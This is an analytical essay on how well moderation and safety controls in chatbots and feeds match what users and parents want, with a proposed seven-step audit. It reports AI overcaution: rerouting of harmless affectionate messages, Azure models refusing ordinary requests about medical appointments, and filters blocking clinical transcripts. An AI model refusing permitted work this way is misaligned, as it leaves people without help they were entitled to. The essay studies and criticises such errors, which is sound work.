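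The wording of the category determines what counts as a mistake. Suppose someone tells the chatbot about a happy reunion with their sister and gets a reply from a different model. The switch is an obvious error if the category is acute distress, but correct if it is emotional topics. OpenAI's public description of the category changed enough between the two statements that many possible false positives would now count as correct decisions, even if the classifier itself had not improved.

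The best-documented complaint comes from a small test by a pseudonymous user, Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. Lex examined 48 exchanges with a persona called Nexus, using technical data showing which model had replied. The message "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with GPT-5, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to a model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety. Lex concluded that any emotional or persona-based wording triggered the switch.

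The evidence does not support "any". Lex selected exchanges that had been rerouted and looked for what they had in common, so this can't show how many affectionate messages were not rerouted. The messages in the paired example differ in both the praise and the name, and earlier messages may also have affected the result. The example is also a slightly odd case of an overruled choice, because Lex had selected GPT-5-Auto, a setting in which ChatGPT already picks the model. Still, it shows that a message with no sign of distress could be rerouted, which is consistent with Turley's description.

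BusinessGhana reported that many experts and users welcomed the safeguards, while others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children. OpenAI had given itself 120 days to make improvements.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses this kind of rerouting. A later OpenAI post, *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations*, describes a different approach to rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short notes about worrying things a user said earlier, and ChatGPT takes them into account when it replies. The notes are temporary, and the company says it uses them only for serious safety concerns. They could change the tone of an answer without a switch to another model, but the post doesn't establish that OpenAI has stopped switching models.

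### Who pays for caution?

OpenAI's case for caution on age is fairly strong. Its 2025 announcement said the company puts teen safety "ahead of privacy and freedom" when they conflict. An adult placed in the teen version can usually leave it, but a fourteen-year-old placed in the adult version has little reason to report the mistake. If the harm to that child is much worse than the inconvenience to the adult, it makes sense to misclassify many more adults as teens in order to avoid misclassifying a few teens as adults.

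Let *p* be the probability that a user is a minor, *M* the cost of treating a minor as an adult and *A* the cost of treating an adult as a minor. Putting the user in the teen version does less expected harm when:

*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *M*)

If *M* is nine times *A*, OpenAI should treat anyone with at least a 10% chance of being under 18 as a minor. Nine out of ten users at that threshold would be adults, so a large number of annoyed adults doesn't prove that the classifier is bad or that OpenAI has set it up carelessly.

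The weak point is *A*, because OpenAI estimates this burden but the misclassified adults bear it. If the company thinks of it as thirty seconds with a phone camera, *A* is tiny, the formula gives a very low threshold, and more adults will need to use the override. The burden is much greater for someone who has no valid document, whose account doesn't offer verification, or who talks to ChatGPT about an abusive partner and doesn't want their face or legal name linked to the account. An average value of *A* hides these people, much as an average error rate hides a badly served group.

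This is no reason for OpenAI to wait for proof before protecting anyone, but the case for a low threshold depends on how many adults are wrongly restricted, how many try to verify their age and how many succeed. If half of them gave up on verifying, *A* would have to include months of unwanted restrictions.

Wrongly rerouting a user probably does less harm than wrongly placing an adult in the teen version, because the user still gets an answer and doesn't have to show identification. Failing to detect someone who is about to hurt themselves could lead to their death. That risk justifies a good deal of overcaution about acute distress, but much less about emotional subjects in general. Unlike adults placed in the teen version, rerouted users in 2025 had no announced way to contest the decision, and they might not have known that a decision had been made.

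A visible notice would have easily fixed the second problem. Offering an opt-out is harder, because someone in a crisis may be deeply attached to the model they chose and would be among the first to turn the safeguard off. OpenAI could reasonably refuse an opt-out in cases of acute distress and still offer one to the person who only wanted to thank Nexus.

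## Do the available settings match what users mean?

Even a classifier that made no mistakes would give some users the wrong results. It would sort every item correctly by the provider's definitions, but users can only choose from the categories and sliders the provider offers, which may not match what they want.

### When no category fits

*What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* reports interviews with 12 people who are distressed by seemingly ordinary online content. Aisha (a pseudonym), who had recently had a miscarriage, was devastated by a friend's pregnancy announcement. Rex, who was recovering from binge-eating disorder, wanted to see his friends but not the food in so many of their photos. Another participant had such a severe phobia of centipedes that they threw and broke their phone when they saw a picture of one. The researchers looked for people whom existing tools had failed,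 partly through forums about phobias and trauma, so the interviews can't show how common such needs are. But platforms have no category for pregnancy announcements or restaurant meals, so a better classifier for violence or nudity wouldn't help Aisha or Rex.

A category can also cover too much. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* defines the categories that businesses can filter when they use AI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. "Violence" includes descriptions of weapons, "sexual" includes language about anatomy and romantic relationships, and "self-harm" includes eating disorders. An app developer who wants to treat suicide and eating disorders differently has only one setting for both.

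Müller (2025), who was using Azure to transcribe psychology and psychiatry sessions, complained on a Microsoft forum that the filters blocked material clinicians had to document. The classifier may have identified the subject correctly, since a patient who describes hurting themselves is talking about self-harm. In that case, a more accurate classifier would not have helped. But the classifier may instead have made a mistake, since Microsoft's guidance treats medical discussion as safe.

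### What a slider moves

*Safety settings*, Google's guide for Gemini developers, describes three levels of blocking for each category, called "block few", "block some" and "block most". The filter rates each item's probability of being unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and "block some" stops anything rated medium or high. Like OpenAI's scores, these ratings measure how confident the classifier is that the material is unsafe, not how severe the material is, so "block few" doesn't necessarily stop the worst material.

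This slider controls only how the app treats doubtful cases. A perfect classifier would rate every item with certainty, so nothing would get a low or medium rating, and all three levels would block the same things.

Azure's filters use some of the same words for a different scale. They grade content as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* explains that the medium setting blocks anything graded medium or high.

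Suppose a novel contains a restrained love scene that is unmistakably about sex. Google's classifier would probably rate the scene as very likely to be sexual, so its medium setting, "block some", would stop it. Microsoft's guidance puts fiction and "depictions at low intensity" at the low level, so Azure's medium setting would let it through. If a developer moved a reading app from one company's models to the other's and kept the setting at medium, the app would block different passages, even if neither classifier made a mistake.

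Azure's severity levels also depend on context, not only on how upsetting something is. The "safe" level includes material about violence or self-harm in journalistic, scientific or medical contexts. That could help the parent with the Somme essay, because a plain historical account might well count as safe. But a parent who expected the filter to stop gruesome news reports would be disappointed. The adjustable filters in the Gemini guide have no violence category, so a homework app that relied on them would have no slider for the soldier's letter.

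According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the same filter level can even have two meanings within Google's cloud service. The filter gives each item a probability score and a severity score. When developers configure it in code, it blocks an item by default if either score reaches the chosen level. The sliders in Google's web console use only the probability score. In one sample response, the hate-speech probability is negligible (0.11) but the severity is low (0.28). At the strictest setting, the code default would block that response, but the slider would not.

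Defaults differ too, so leaving the settings alone doesn't avoid the problem. Microsoft sets its filters to medium by default for text models and to the stricter low level for image models. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, though an older version of its guide gave medium as the default. Labels can also mislead. A table in Microsoft's overview of its guardrails labels the setting that flags the most content "Least restrictive" and the one that flags the least "Most restrictive". These labels look reversed, and an administrator who trusted them when seeking the strictest filter would choose the loosest.

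Moving a slider also doesn't change which requests the model itself refuses. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, reported setting the violence and self-harm filters to their lowest level of blocking. Requests about booking medical appointments and running a job portal still got the reply "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request". Azure normally returns an error code when its filter blocks a request, so the refusal probably came from the model, although the post doesn't confirm this.

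### How much people disagree

Even if a provider fixed all of this and offered a clearly labelled severity slider, somebody would still have to decide what counts as mild or severe, and people disagree about that a lot.

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), 17,280 Americans each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the anonymous forum 4chan. Five people rated each comment, and all five gave the same rating for only 15% of the comments. Even when all five considered a comment toxic, they chose the same reasons, such as "insult" or "threat", only 0.4% of the time. A separate switch for each kind of abuse would therefore catch different comments from the ones many users expected. The researchers chose many comments that people were likely to dispute, so there would be less disagreement about an ordinary feed.

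Some of the differences were related to people's circumstances. The odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.33 times as high for parents as for other people, and 1.84 times as high for those who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. But knowing someone's group helped little in choosing a setting for them. Kumar and colleagues looked for the threshold on Perspective's toxicity score that best suited each participant. These personal thresholds raised accuracy to 68%, from 37% with a single threshold for everybody. Separate thresholds for each age group raised it only to 44%, and other groupings helped even less.

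The 86% makes personal thresholds look better than they were. The researchers had chosen the single threshold to maximise a measure that rewards catching unwanted comments, and that threshold seems to have hidden nearly every comment. Its precision was 35%, which suggests that participants wanted to hide only about a third of the comments. A filter that hid nothing would then have been right about 65% of the time, almost as often as the personal thresholds. The researchers also seem to have used the same 20 comments to choose each person's threshold and to measure its accuracy.

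Adjusting a threshold helps little if the classifier ranks comments in the wrong order for the user. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, though none of the five raters found it at all toxic. It gave only 0.48 to an all-caps insult aimed at Republicans that raters considered fairly toxic. No slider position could hide the insult without also hiding the compliment.

### Counting the people who were outvoted

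Published accuracy figures usually don't reflect this disagreement. Developers often ask several people to label each item, treat the majority's answer as the truth and count how often the classifier matches it, which ignores the labellers in the minority. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to include them.

They first had to separate real differences of opinion from carelessness, because people sometimes contradict themselves when they see the same comment twice. Let *r* be how often that happens, and let *p* be the chance that any one answer differs from the answer the person would usually give. Two answers to the same yes-or-no question conflict when exactly one of them is unusual, so:

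*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) ÷ 2

For one group of disputed comments, labellers contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so *p* was about 17.6%. If a share *s* of labellers called a comment toxic, the estimated share who really hold that view is:

(*s* − *p*) ÷ (1 − 2*p*)

If six out of ten labellers called one of these comments toxic, the formula corrects for careless answers and raises that share to about 65%, which still leaves about a third of people disagreeing with the majority. Gordon and colleagues then drew new labels in these proportions and measured classifiers against them.

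One classifier for toxic comments scored 0.97 against majority labels but only 0.73 against the new labels. (The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one, so guessing would get 0.5.) A hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority's answer also scored 0.73 against the new labels. It caught only 49% of the cases in which an individual labeller considered a comment toxic, because it missed every case in which that labeller was in the minority. Someone who switched on such a filter might therefore still see many of the comments they wanted it to hide.

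The researchers also calculated how often a classifier that always matched the majority would agree with individual labellers on other tasks:

| Task | Agreement with individuals |
|---|---|
| Judging whether an article is credible | 62.6% |
| Rating how adult a web page is | 79.5% |
| Naming the object in a photograph | 91.1% |
| Choosing the right meaning of a word | 99.7% |

Even if a web filter rated every page as most people would, it could therefore still contradict about one person in five. These figures depend on how researchers estimate carelessness. A second method raised the figure for web pages to 83.5% and the toxicity score to 0.81.

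Newer research suggests that how much people disagree depends heavily on the material. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) measured disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1. Most comments in the collection that Gordon and colleagues used scored between 0.4 and 0.8, while most of those in a collection from Wikipedia scored below 0.1. Expertise doesn't necessarily produce agreement. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites a study in which researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech had an agreement score of only 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

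Some disagreements between annotators matter less than they seem to. *ToxiREX* (2026), a collection of comments labelled in detail, sorts its annotators' disagreements by cause. Some are plain errors, some are between two correct answers, and some follow automatically from an earlier disagreement. The last category is for disagreements the annotators couldn't explain in any of these ways.

A follow-up, *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022), proposes that developers decide openly whose judgement a classifier should follow, as if they were selecting a jury. For a personal setting, the jury could be a single person.

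### What parents and users ask for

The exchanges that Driscoll and colleagues showed to parents mostly looked harmless. A child's question about watching the stars from the roof contains no sex, violence or self-harm, so a perfect classifier for those categories would allow it. Parents worried about it because the child might not understand the danger. They wanted a chatbot to consider the child's age and the family's values, which no filter category describes. Most also wanted an immediate alert when their child asked about something sensitive or worrying, which would mean far more alerts than OpenAI thinks appropriate.

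The parents had children aged 6 to 18, and each exchange consisted of one question and one answer. The researchers picked exchanges that had worried some parents in an earlier round, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of control parents would like than of how often they would need them.

Rex may need a different kind of setting, because he would lose touch with his friends if a filter hid every photo with food in it. The researchers who interviewed him built DIY-MOD, a browser extension that changes only the distressing part of a post. It can blur the food in a group photo or redraw it as an impressionist painting, and it marks whatever it has altered. In two user studies, DIY-MOD gave people a greater sense of control and safety. Mistakes should also do less harm than with a normal filter, because a wrongly altered post is still visible.

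### Letting users write the rule

No menu is likely to include pregnancy announcements, so one remedy is to let Aisha describe what she wants to avoid. Large language models make this practical. A policy-following classifier, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, classifies each item using a written rule supplied with it, so a change to Aisha's rule can take effect on the next post.

The hard part is writing a rule that the model applies as the user intended. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) describes a tool that helps. Each rule has a general description, lists of what to catch and what to leave alone, and four examples. The language model classifies every comment five times, in shuffled batches, and the tool uses the majority answer. If the five answers conflict, the rule may be unclear, so the tool shows the comment to the user and has the user decide. It also groups the filter's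 mistakes by likely cause and suggests small changes to the rule, and the user picks one.

Sixteen social media users, most of them graduate students, tested the tool. Each chose either a filter for political hate speech or one for comments that shared detailed knowledge of food and culture, and labelled 200 comments according to their own view of what it should catch. The tool used 100 of the labels to build and improve the filter, and the researchers used the other 100 to test it. They also tried a fully automatic method of improving the rule:

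| Version of the filter | Accuracy | Precision | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 57% | 71% | 51% |
| After three rounds of changes by the user | 64% | 72% | 60% |
| After three rounds of automatic changes | 63% | 73% | 60% |

After three rounds, the filters still got 36 comments in 100 wrong. The researchers had chosen the comments so that nearly half would fit the description, which means that tossing a coin would have got about 50 right. (They also report an F1 score, which combines precision and the share caught, of 0.76. The averages in the table would allow no more than about 0.65, so accuracy seems the safer figure.)

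The test was harder than everyday use in some ways. The researchers made the original descriptions vague on purpose, and most comments in a real feed would be irrelevant to the rule and easy to leave alone. The labels were also imperfect. For the toxic comments that Gordon and colleagues studied, a person's answer differed from their usual one about 12% of the time. If that held here, even a perfect filter would appear to make about 12 mistakes in 100. One participant changed their mind about some comments while improving the filter, but the test labels were not updated. The filters probably matched people's considered wishes somewhat better than the 64% figure indicates, though nobody knows by how much.

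All 16 participants preferred guiding the changes to leaving them to the automatic method. They also thought their own changes worked better, although the measured accuracy was almost the same. People may have more faith in a filter they helped to write, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that it does what they want. The preference still matters, because participants said they could choose which mistakes to fix first and understand what each change did.

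Participants found improving the filter fairly demanding. Sessions lasted 93 minutes on average, including the labelling and interviews, and many people would give up long before that.

### Three weeks with YouTube creators

Wang and colleagues also built the tool into Puffin, a system for managing YouTube comments, and ten creators used it for three weeks. Their audiences ranged from fewer than 500 subscribers to more than a million. The creators spent about three hours each and made 41 filters in total, many of which no platform would offer as a standard category. One filter, made by a creator of videos about natural disasters, was meant to catch people pushing political agendas or conspiracy theories. Another was meant to find questions about wheelchair life so that the creator could answer them.

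The creators were generally pleased, and six of the ten were interested in using Puffin after the study. The researchers didn't measure the filters' accuracy against a full set of the creators' own labels, so this part of the study is weaker evidence of fidelity than the lab test.

Some of the remaining errors came from missing information. A filter for irrelevant comments worked badly because Puffin had access to the comments but not to what was in the video. One creator's filter for personal attacks caught two viewers insulting each other, when she only wanted to catch attacks on herself. In cases like these, the filter would make mistakes without the video or the rest of the thread, even if the creator wrote a clear rule and the model interpreted it correctly.

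Puffin's language model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, cost about $20 to $30 per creator per week, even though the researchers limited how many old comments it processed. Newer models should be cheaper and may follow rules more accurately, but a user's vague words would still be open to interpretation.

### Exceptions that people don't foresee

The most serious objection to written rules is that people don't know their own exceptions in advance. The creator with the disaster videos thought he knew what he wanted until he had to label some comments for Puffin. He then realised, "I myself don't have very clearly formed preferences".

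*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 400 people designing feeds for the social network Bluesky. All of them first wrote a description of the feed they wanted. A language model then interviewed some of them about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it and which features of a post they would like or dislike. For example, someone who wanted lighthearted humour might have to decide how much sarcasm to allow. The others got similar instructions but revised their descriptions without an interviewer.

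In the interview group, 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the one from their original description and 23% had no preference. The people who worked alone were split almost evenly between their old and new feeds. The objection therefore seems right about an empty text box, since more writing brought no significant improvement, but less persuasive against a tool that suggests cases the user hasn't considered. Still, just over half of the interviewed participants didn't prefer the new feed, and a feed that someone enjoys more could still contain many mistakes. An unforeseen exception might also matter little in a humour feed, where the user only sees a dull joke, but in a child's filter it could keep the child from getting an answer about abuse.

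Parents would have a harder time improving a rule than the YouTube creators did. The creators read their own comments and could open a list of everything the filter had caught, so they found mistakes during their normal work. Parents would have to read their child's conversations to find mistakes, which would take a lot of time and leave the child with no privacy.

A tool could instead show parents invented conversations, much as Driscoll and colleagues did, and ask how the chatbot should have replied. The parent with the Somme essay might write "no graphic violence, except for history homework" and think that was enough. The tool could then show a roleplay, supposedly for history class, in which the child's character bleeds to death in a trench. The parent could correct the rule before the child saw such a scene, without reading any real messages.

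## How should an audit measure fidelity?

To measure fidelity, an auditor has to know both what the system did with a message and what the person who chose the setting would have done with it. Most of the tests described so far recorded only what the system did, and compared it with a vendor's definitions, strangers' labels or, in Ersoz and colleagues' study of ChatGPT, another chatbot's assessment.

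The audit set out here has seven steps. As an example, suppose a chatbot for teenagers has a parental setting called "reduce sexual content" that can be set to off, standard or strict. The setting and its numbers are imaginary.

### Step 1: Ask the setter first

The auditor measures the setting against what the people who turned it on want, so the auditor recruits 60 parents who have it switched on. Each parent reads exchanges between teenagers and the chatbot one at a time and decides whether the chatbot should answer or hold back in each. The exchanges come from other families who agreed to share them, so no parent reads their own child's messages.

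In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people with no programming experience to label 100 YouTube comments each as "keep" or "remove" before building their own filters. They then scored each filter against its maker's labels. A majority vote would have been a poor substitute for these individual labels, because for half of the comments no more than 75% of the participants agreed.

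Parents should decide without knowing what the chatbot did. A parent who sees a refusal may assume there was a good reason for it, and parents who drifted towards the system's decisions would make the control look more faithful than it is. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) gives a related warning that when people label videos with an AI's suggestions in front of them, higher agreement may mean fewer arbitrary differences or the loss of real differences of opinion.

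Parents also contradict themselves, so the auditor shows them some exchanges twice. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) used this method with people learning to spot social influence techniques, and compared their labels for the same texts before and after the main round of annotation. If parents change their answer on one in five repeated exchanges, the formula from Gordon and colleagues implies that about 11% of their answers differ from the ones they would usually give.

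The auditor can catch some of these slips by asking the parent to review the exchanges on which parent and control disagreed, mixed with an equal number on which they agreed. If the parent reviewed only the disagreements, every correction would raise the control's measured fidelity.

### Step 2: Draw two samples

Auditors should draw one sample at random from real use, because only such a sample can show how often errors happen. Getting it usually requires the provider's cooperation or a legal right to the data. Suppose the 60 parents judge 50 random exchanges each, 3,000 in all, and would have wanted 2,985 answered and 15 withheld. On the standard setting, the control wrongly blocks 12 of the 2,985, or 0.4%. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated to contain the true rate in about 95% of such audits, runs from 0.2% to 0.7%.

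The control also stops 11 of the 15 unwanted exchanges (73%), but the interval for this rate runs from 48% to 89%. A random sample this size therefore estimates overblocking well but is nearly useless for estimating underblocking. It would also contain only about 30 questions on sexual health, too few to show whether the control does badly on them.

The auditor therefore draws another sample, enriched with sensitive subjects, and has the parents judge that too. This table sorts it by subject and by what the parent decided, and gives the share of exchanges that the chatbot withheld at each position:

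| Subject | Parent's decision | Exchanges | Off | Standard (95% interval) | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual health | Answer | 200 | 4% | 18% (13–24%) | 31% |
| LGBT subjects | Answer | 200 | 1% | 12% (8–17%) | 15% |
| Literature and history | Answer | 200 | 2% | 7% (4–11%) | 20% |
| Everything else | Answer | 300 | 0% | 0% (0–1%) | 1% |
| Explicit requests | Withhold | 150 | 80% | 94% (89–97%) | 96% |
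| Roleplay that turns sexual | Withhold | 150 | 40% | 60% (52–67%) | 64% |

In the first four rows, every withheld answer is a mistake. On the standard setting there are 74 of them in 900 exchanges, or 8.2%, but an auditor who published that as the error rate would exaggerate it more than twentyfold, because sensitive subjects are much rarer in real use. To correct for this, the auditor weights each row's error rate by that subject's share of real use. If sexual health makes up 1% of the exchanges that parents would allow, LGBT subjects 0.5%, literature and history 1.5% and everything else 97%, then:

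overall rate = (1% × 18%) + (0.5% × 12%) + (1.5% × 7%) + (97% × 0%) ≈ 0.35%

That is close to the 0.4% from the random sample, which is reassuring.

Finding no errors in "everything else" only puts an upper limit on the true error rate there. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent exchanges is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is just under 5%, so an auditor who sees no errors in 300 exchanges can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. But a 1% error rate in "everything else" would still mean many mistakes and would raise the overall rate to about 1.3%, which only the random sample rules out.

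The calculation also assumes that the 300 exchanges are independent. If they came from ten conversations of thirty messages each, the errors would tend to cluster. For conversations of *m* messages whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the sample is worth only:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.2, 300 messages give about as much information as 44 independent ones, so finding no errors puts the true error rate below about 7%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent messages would give. Similarly, the intervals in the table are probably a little too narrow, because each parent judged many exchanges and a lenient parent affects several rows.

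### Step 3: Switch the control off

The "off" column separates the control's effect from the chatbot's ordinary behaviour. A company could truthfully advertise that the chatbot refuses 94% of explicit requests with the control set to standard. But the chatbot refuses 80% with the control off, so the control adds only 14 percentage points. It does, however, account for 22 of the 24 wrong refusals on LGBT subjects.

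Running the same exchanges at each position also makes the comparison more precise. If moving from off to standard newly withholds *b* exchanges out of *n* and newly releases *c*, then:

change = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*, with a standard error of √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

Suppose *b* is 28 and *c* is 0 for sexual health. The setting then withholds 14 points more, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 19 points. The auditor should also run the "off" position twice, since chatbots sometimes change their answers for no visible reason.

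### Mozilla's placebo button

The best-known test of this kind examined YouTube's feedback buttons. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports an experiment by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Clicking this button triggered either one of YouTube's four controls or a placebo that sent YouTube nothing, and the extension chose which at random for each person. Another group got no button. Mozilla compared the design to a medical trial, in which the placebo group shows what would have happened anyway.

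Between December 2021 and June 2022 the experiment had 22,722 participants, though only 6,147 of them rejected any videos, according to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*. They rejected 30,314. Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube recommended afterwards, and 24 research assistants judged whether the two were too similar in 44,434 of those pairs. Tubefilter (2022) reported the share of "bad" recommendations in each group, and Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, a web summary, gave the share that each control prevented:

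| What the button sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations | Prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (placebo) | 39% | |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

Comparison with the placebo group shows that the best control had some effect, though much less than people might expect. Without that comparison, 22% would have looked like a complete failure.

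The percentages come from a sample enriched with bad pairs, because Mozilla used a model to choose most of the pairs that its assistants judged. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that the placebo group's rate across all pairs was only about 2.3%. It states in a footnote that comparisons between groups remain valid, which is probably true of the order of the controls but may not be true of the sizes of their effects. To raise the placebo group's rate from 2.3% to 39%, the selection must have favoured bad pairs over acceptable ones by a factor of about 27. If that factor was the same in every group, the 22% for "Don't recommend channel" corresponds to about 1% of all pairs. The control then prevented about 55% of bad recommendations, whereas Mozilla's headline finding was that even the best control prevented less than half.

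Mozilla also skipped step 1, because its assistants decided what counted as similar instead of the people who had rejected the videos. One of its published examples pairs a Fox News clip about Justin Trudeau with a clip from the same host about transgender people, but someone who rejected the first might have been happy to watch the second. According to Gizmodo, YouTube replied that its controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints. If so, some of what Mozilla counted as failure was intended behaviour. That defence is weaker for "Don't recommend channel", which is a fairly exact instruction. Videos from the rejected channel fell from about 0.4% of later recommendations to 0.1%, but did not disappear.

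### Later tests of feeds

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) tested one of the same buttons in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They had automated accounts watch 40 videos on a political or anti-religious topic, then tried to remove that topic from the accounts' recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage, compared with the 11% that Mozilla reported. None of the methods they tried had much effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

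Both results could be right. Liu and colleagues used automated accounts that did nothing but press the button repeatedly, while Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube normally and may have watched more of what they had rejected. The automated test shows what a very persistent user can achieve, and Mozilla's study is closer to showing what an ordinary user gets.

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared the same feed with and without a control. They trained TikTok accounts to show interest in a subject, copied each account's viewing history to new accounts, and had the copies behave differently. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from the share on an account with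 no history.

The effect often didn't last. In 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, some accounts started watching the subject again after 200 videos. The subject came back in 11 of 15 runs for accounts that had only skipped videos, and in 5 of 15 for accounts that had used the button. Kaplan and colleagues add that a statistically significant effect may still fall short of what users expect.

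The same comparison can test a setting based on age. In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) set up automated accounts with different ages and found, in preliminary results, hardly any difference between what young people's and adults' accounts were shown. *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (2025) reports that 83% of the content in TikTok's mode for under-13s was not directed at children. This figure is harder to interpret, because a cooking video for adults isn't "child-directed" but many parents would not mind it.

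### Steps 4 and 5: Compare the settings, then swap the identities

A stricter position should withhold everything that a looser one does, and totals can hide failures to do this. In the table, strict stops 96 of the 150 sexual roleplays and standard stops 90, but a parent who switches to strict might let in 5 of the 90 that standard stopped. If the two positions use the same score and differ only in their thresholds, this can happen only through random variation, so the auditor should rerun those five several times. If they keep getting through, the positions probably work in different ways, for example by giving the chatbot different instructions.

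For step 5, the auditor writes pairs of messages that differ only in who is asking or whom they are about. For example, a girl and a boy might each ask whether it is normal to be nervous before a first date with a boy. Suppose the control treats both versions alike in 177 of 200 pairs, withholds only the gay version in 19 and only the straight version in 4. If identity made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 4 would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000.

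Parents have to judge both versions too, at separate times. Withholding only one is unfaithful if the parent would have answered both, but not if the parent wanted that distinction. The messages should also be new and sound natural, because developers may have trained their classifiers on the standard template sentences, as OpenAI did.

### Step 6: Test whole conversations, and test again

A control that does well on single messages can still do badly on whole conversations, especially when a roleplay becomes sexual so gradually that no single message looks alarming. The auditor should therefore run complete conversations and count how many contain a wrong refusal and in how many the teenager eventually gets a useful answer.

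Comparing settings is harder in multi-turn conversations, because the conversations diverge as soon as one reply differs. Following a script keeps the comparison fair, but the later messages may no longer make sense. The conversation sounds real if the tester improvises, but then each setting gets a different test. Scripts are probably better for comparing settings, and improvisation for finding failures.

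After an update, the auditor should resend many of the same messages. Suppose wrong refusals on sexual health rise from 36 in 200 to 50 in 200. With 200 new questions, the rise would be 7 points, give or take 8, which could easily be chance. With the same 200 questions, if the update newly withheld 20 and newly released 6, the margin would shrink to 5 points. Because the company could tune its classifier to questions it had seen, the auditor should keep them secret and replace some in every round.

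### Step 7: Try the override

Suppose the auditor follows up with 100 teenagers who were wrongly refused an answer. Twelve asked a parent to lift the refusal and nine succeeded, five of them before they needed the answer. The override corrected 9% of the mistakes (95% interval 5–16%), but only 5% in time. The auditor should also split these figures by subject. If eleven of the twelve requests were about homework and one was about contraception, the override is helping least with contraception, where the control makes the most mistakes.

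Testers can send their own requests to measure how fast the override works and how often it succeeds. They should include some requests that the parent would want refused, since an override that grants everything also fails. But an audit needs data from real teenagers to measure how many give up or never knew they could ask.

Research on feeds suggests that those numbers may be large. In Liu and colleagues' survey of 300 American adult YouTube users, 44% did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. Participants in Mozilla's study gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos when they had Mozilla's one-click button and about 37 times when they had only YouTube's own controls, though the difference was statistically significant only after Mozilla left out the heaviest users. *Compass* (2026), a study of a tool that monitors a video feed and suggests adjustments, found that people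 in the comparison group adjusted their feeds by hand fewer than two times on average, even though their feeds matched their preferences less well.

### AI judges that make the same mistakes

The imaginary audit needs parents to make 4,200 decisions and someone to read thousands of replies to check whether the chatbot answered. An auditor might want to use a language model for both tasks.

A model can probably read and label the replies. Kaplan and colleagues had an old version of ChatGPT label TikTok videos by topic, and compared its labels with those of four people who agreed with one another almost perfectly. When it labeled a video as cooking, it was right about 97% of the time, though it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos. Deciding whether a reply is a refusal is a similar task, but deciding whether this parent would have wanted a refusal is much harder, and a model may make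 the same mistakes as the system it is judging. For example, if both treat "condom" as a sexual word, the model will mark a mistaken refusal as correct.

Adding judges helps less than we might expect because their mistakes overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had language models choose the better of two responses and compared their errors. Ten judges built from smaller open models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict, so the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of items.

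Choosing judges from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are more accurate. Hossain and colleagues' strongest judges were about as correlated across companies as within one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a different kind of judge and found that it tended to be wrong on the same cases as LLMs. In Hossain and colleagues' test, adding five weaker models to six strong ones doubled the independent evidence, but the larger panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

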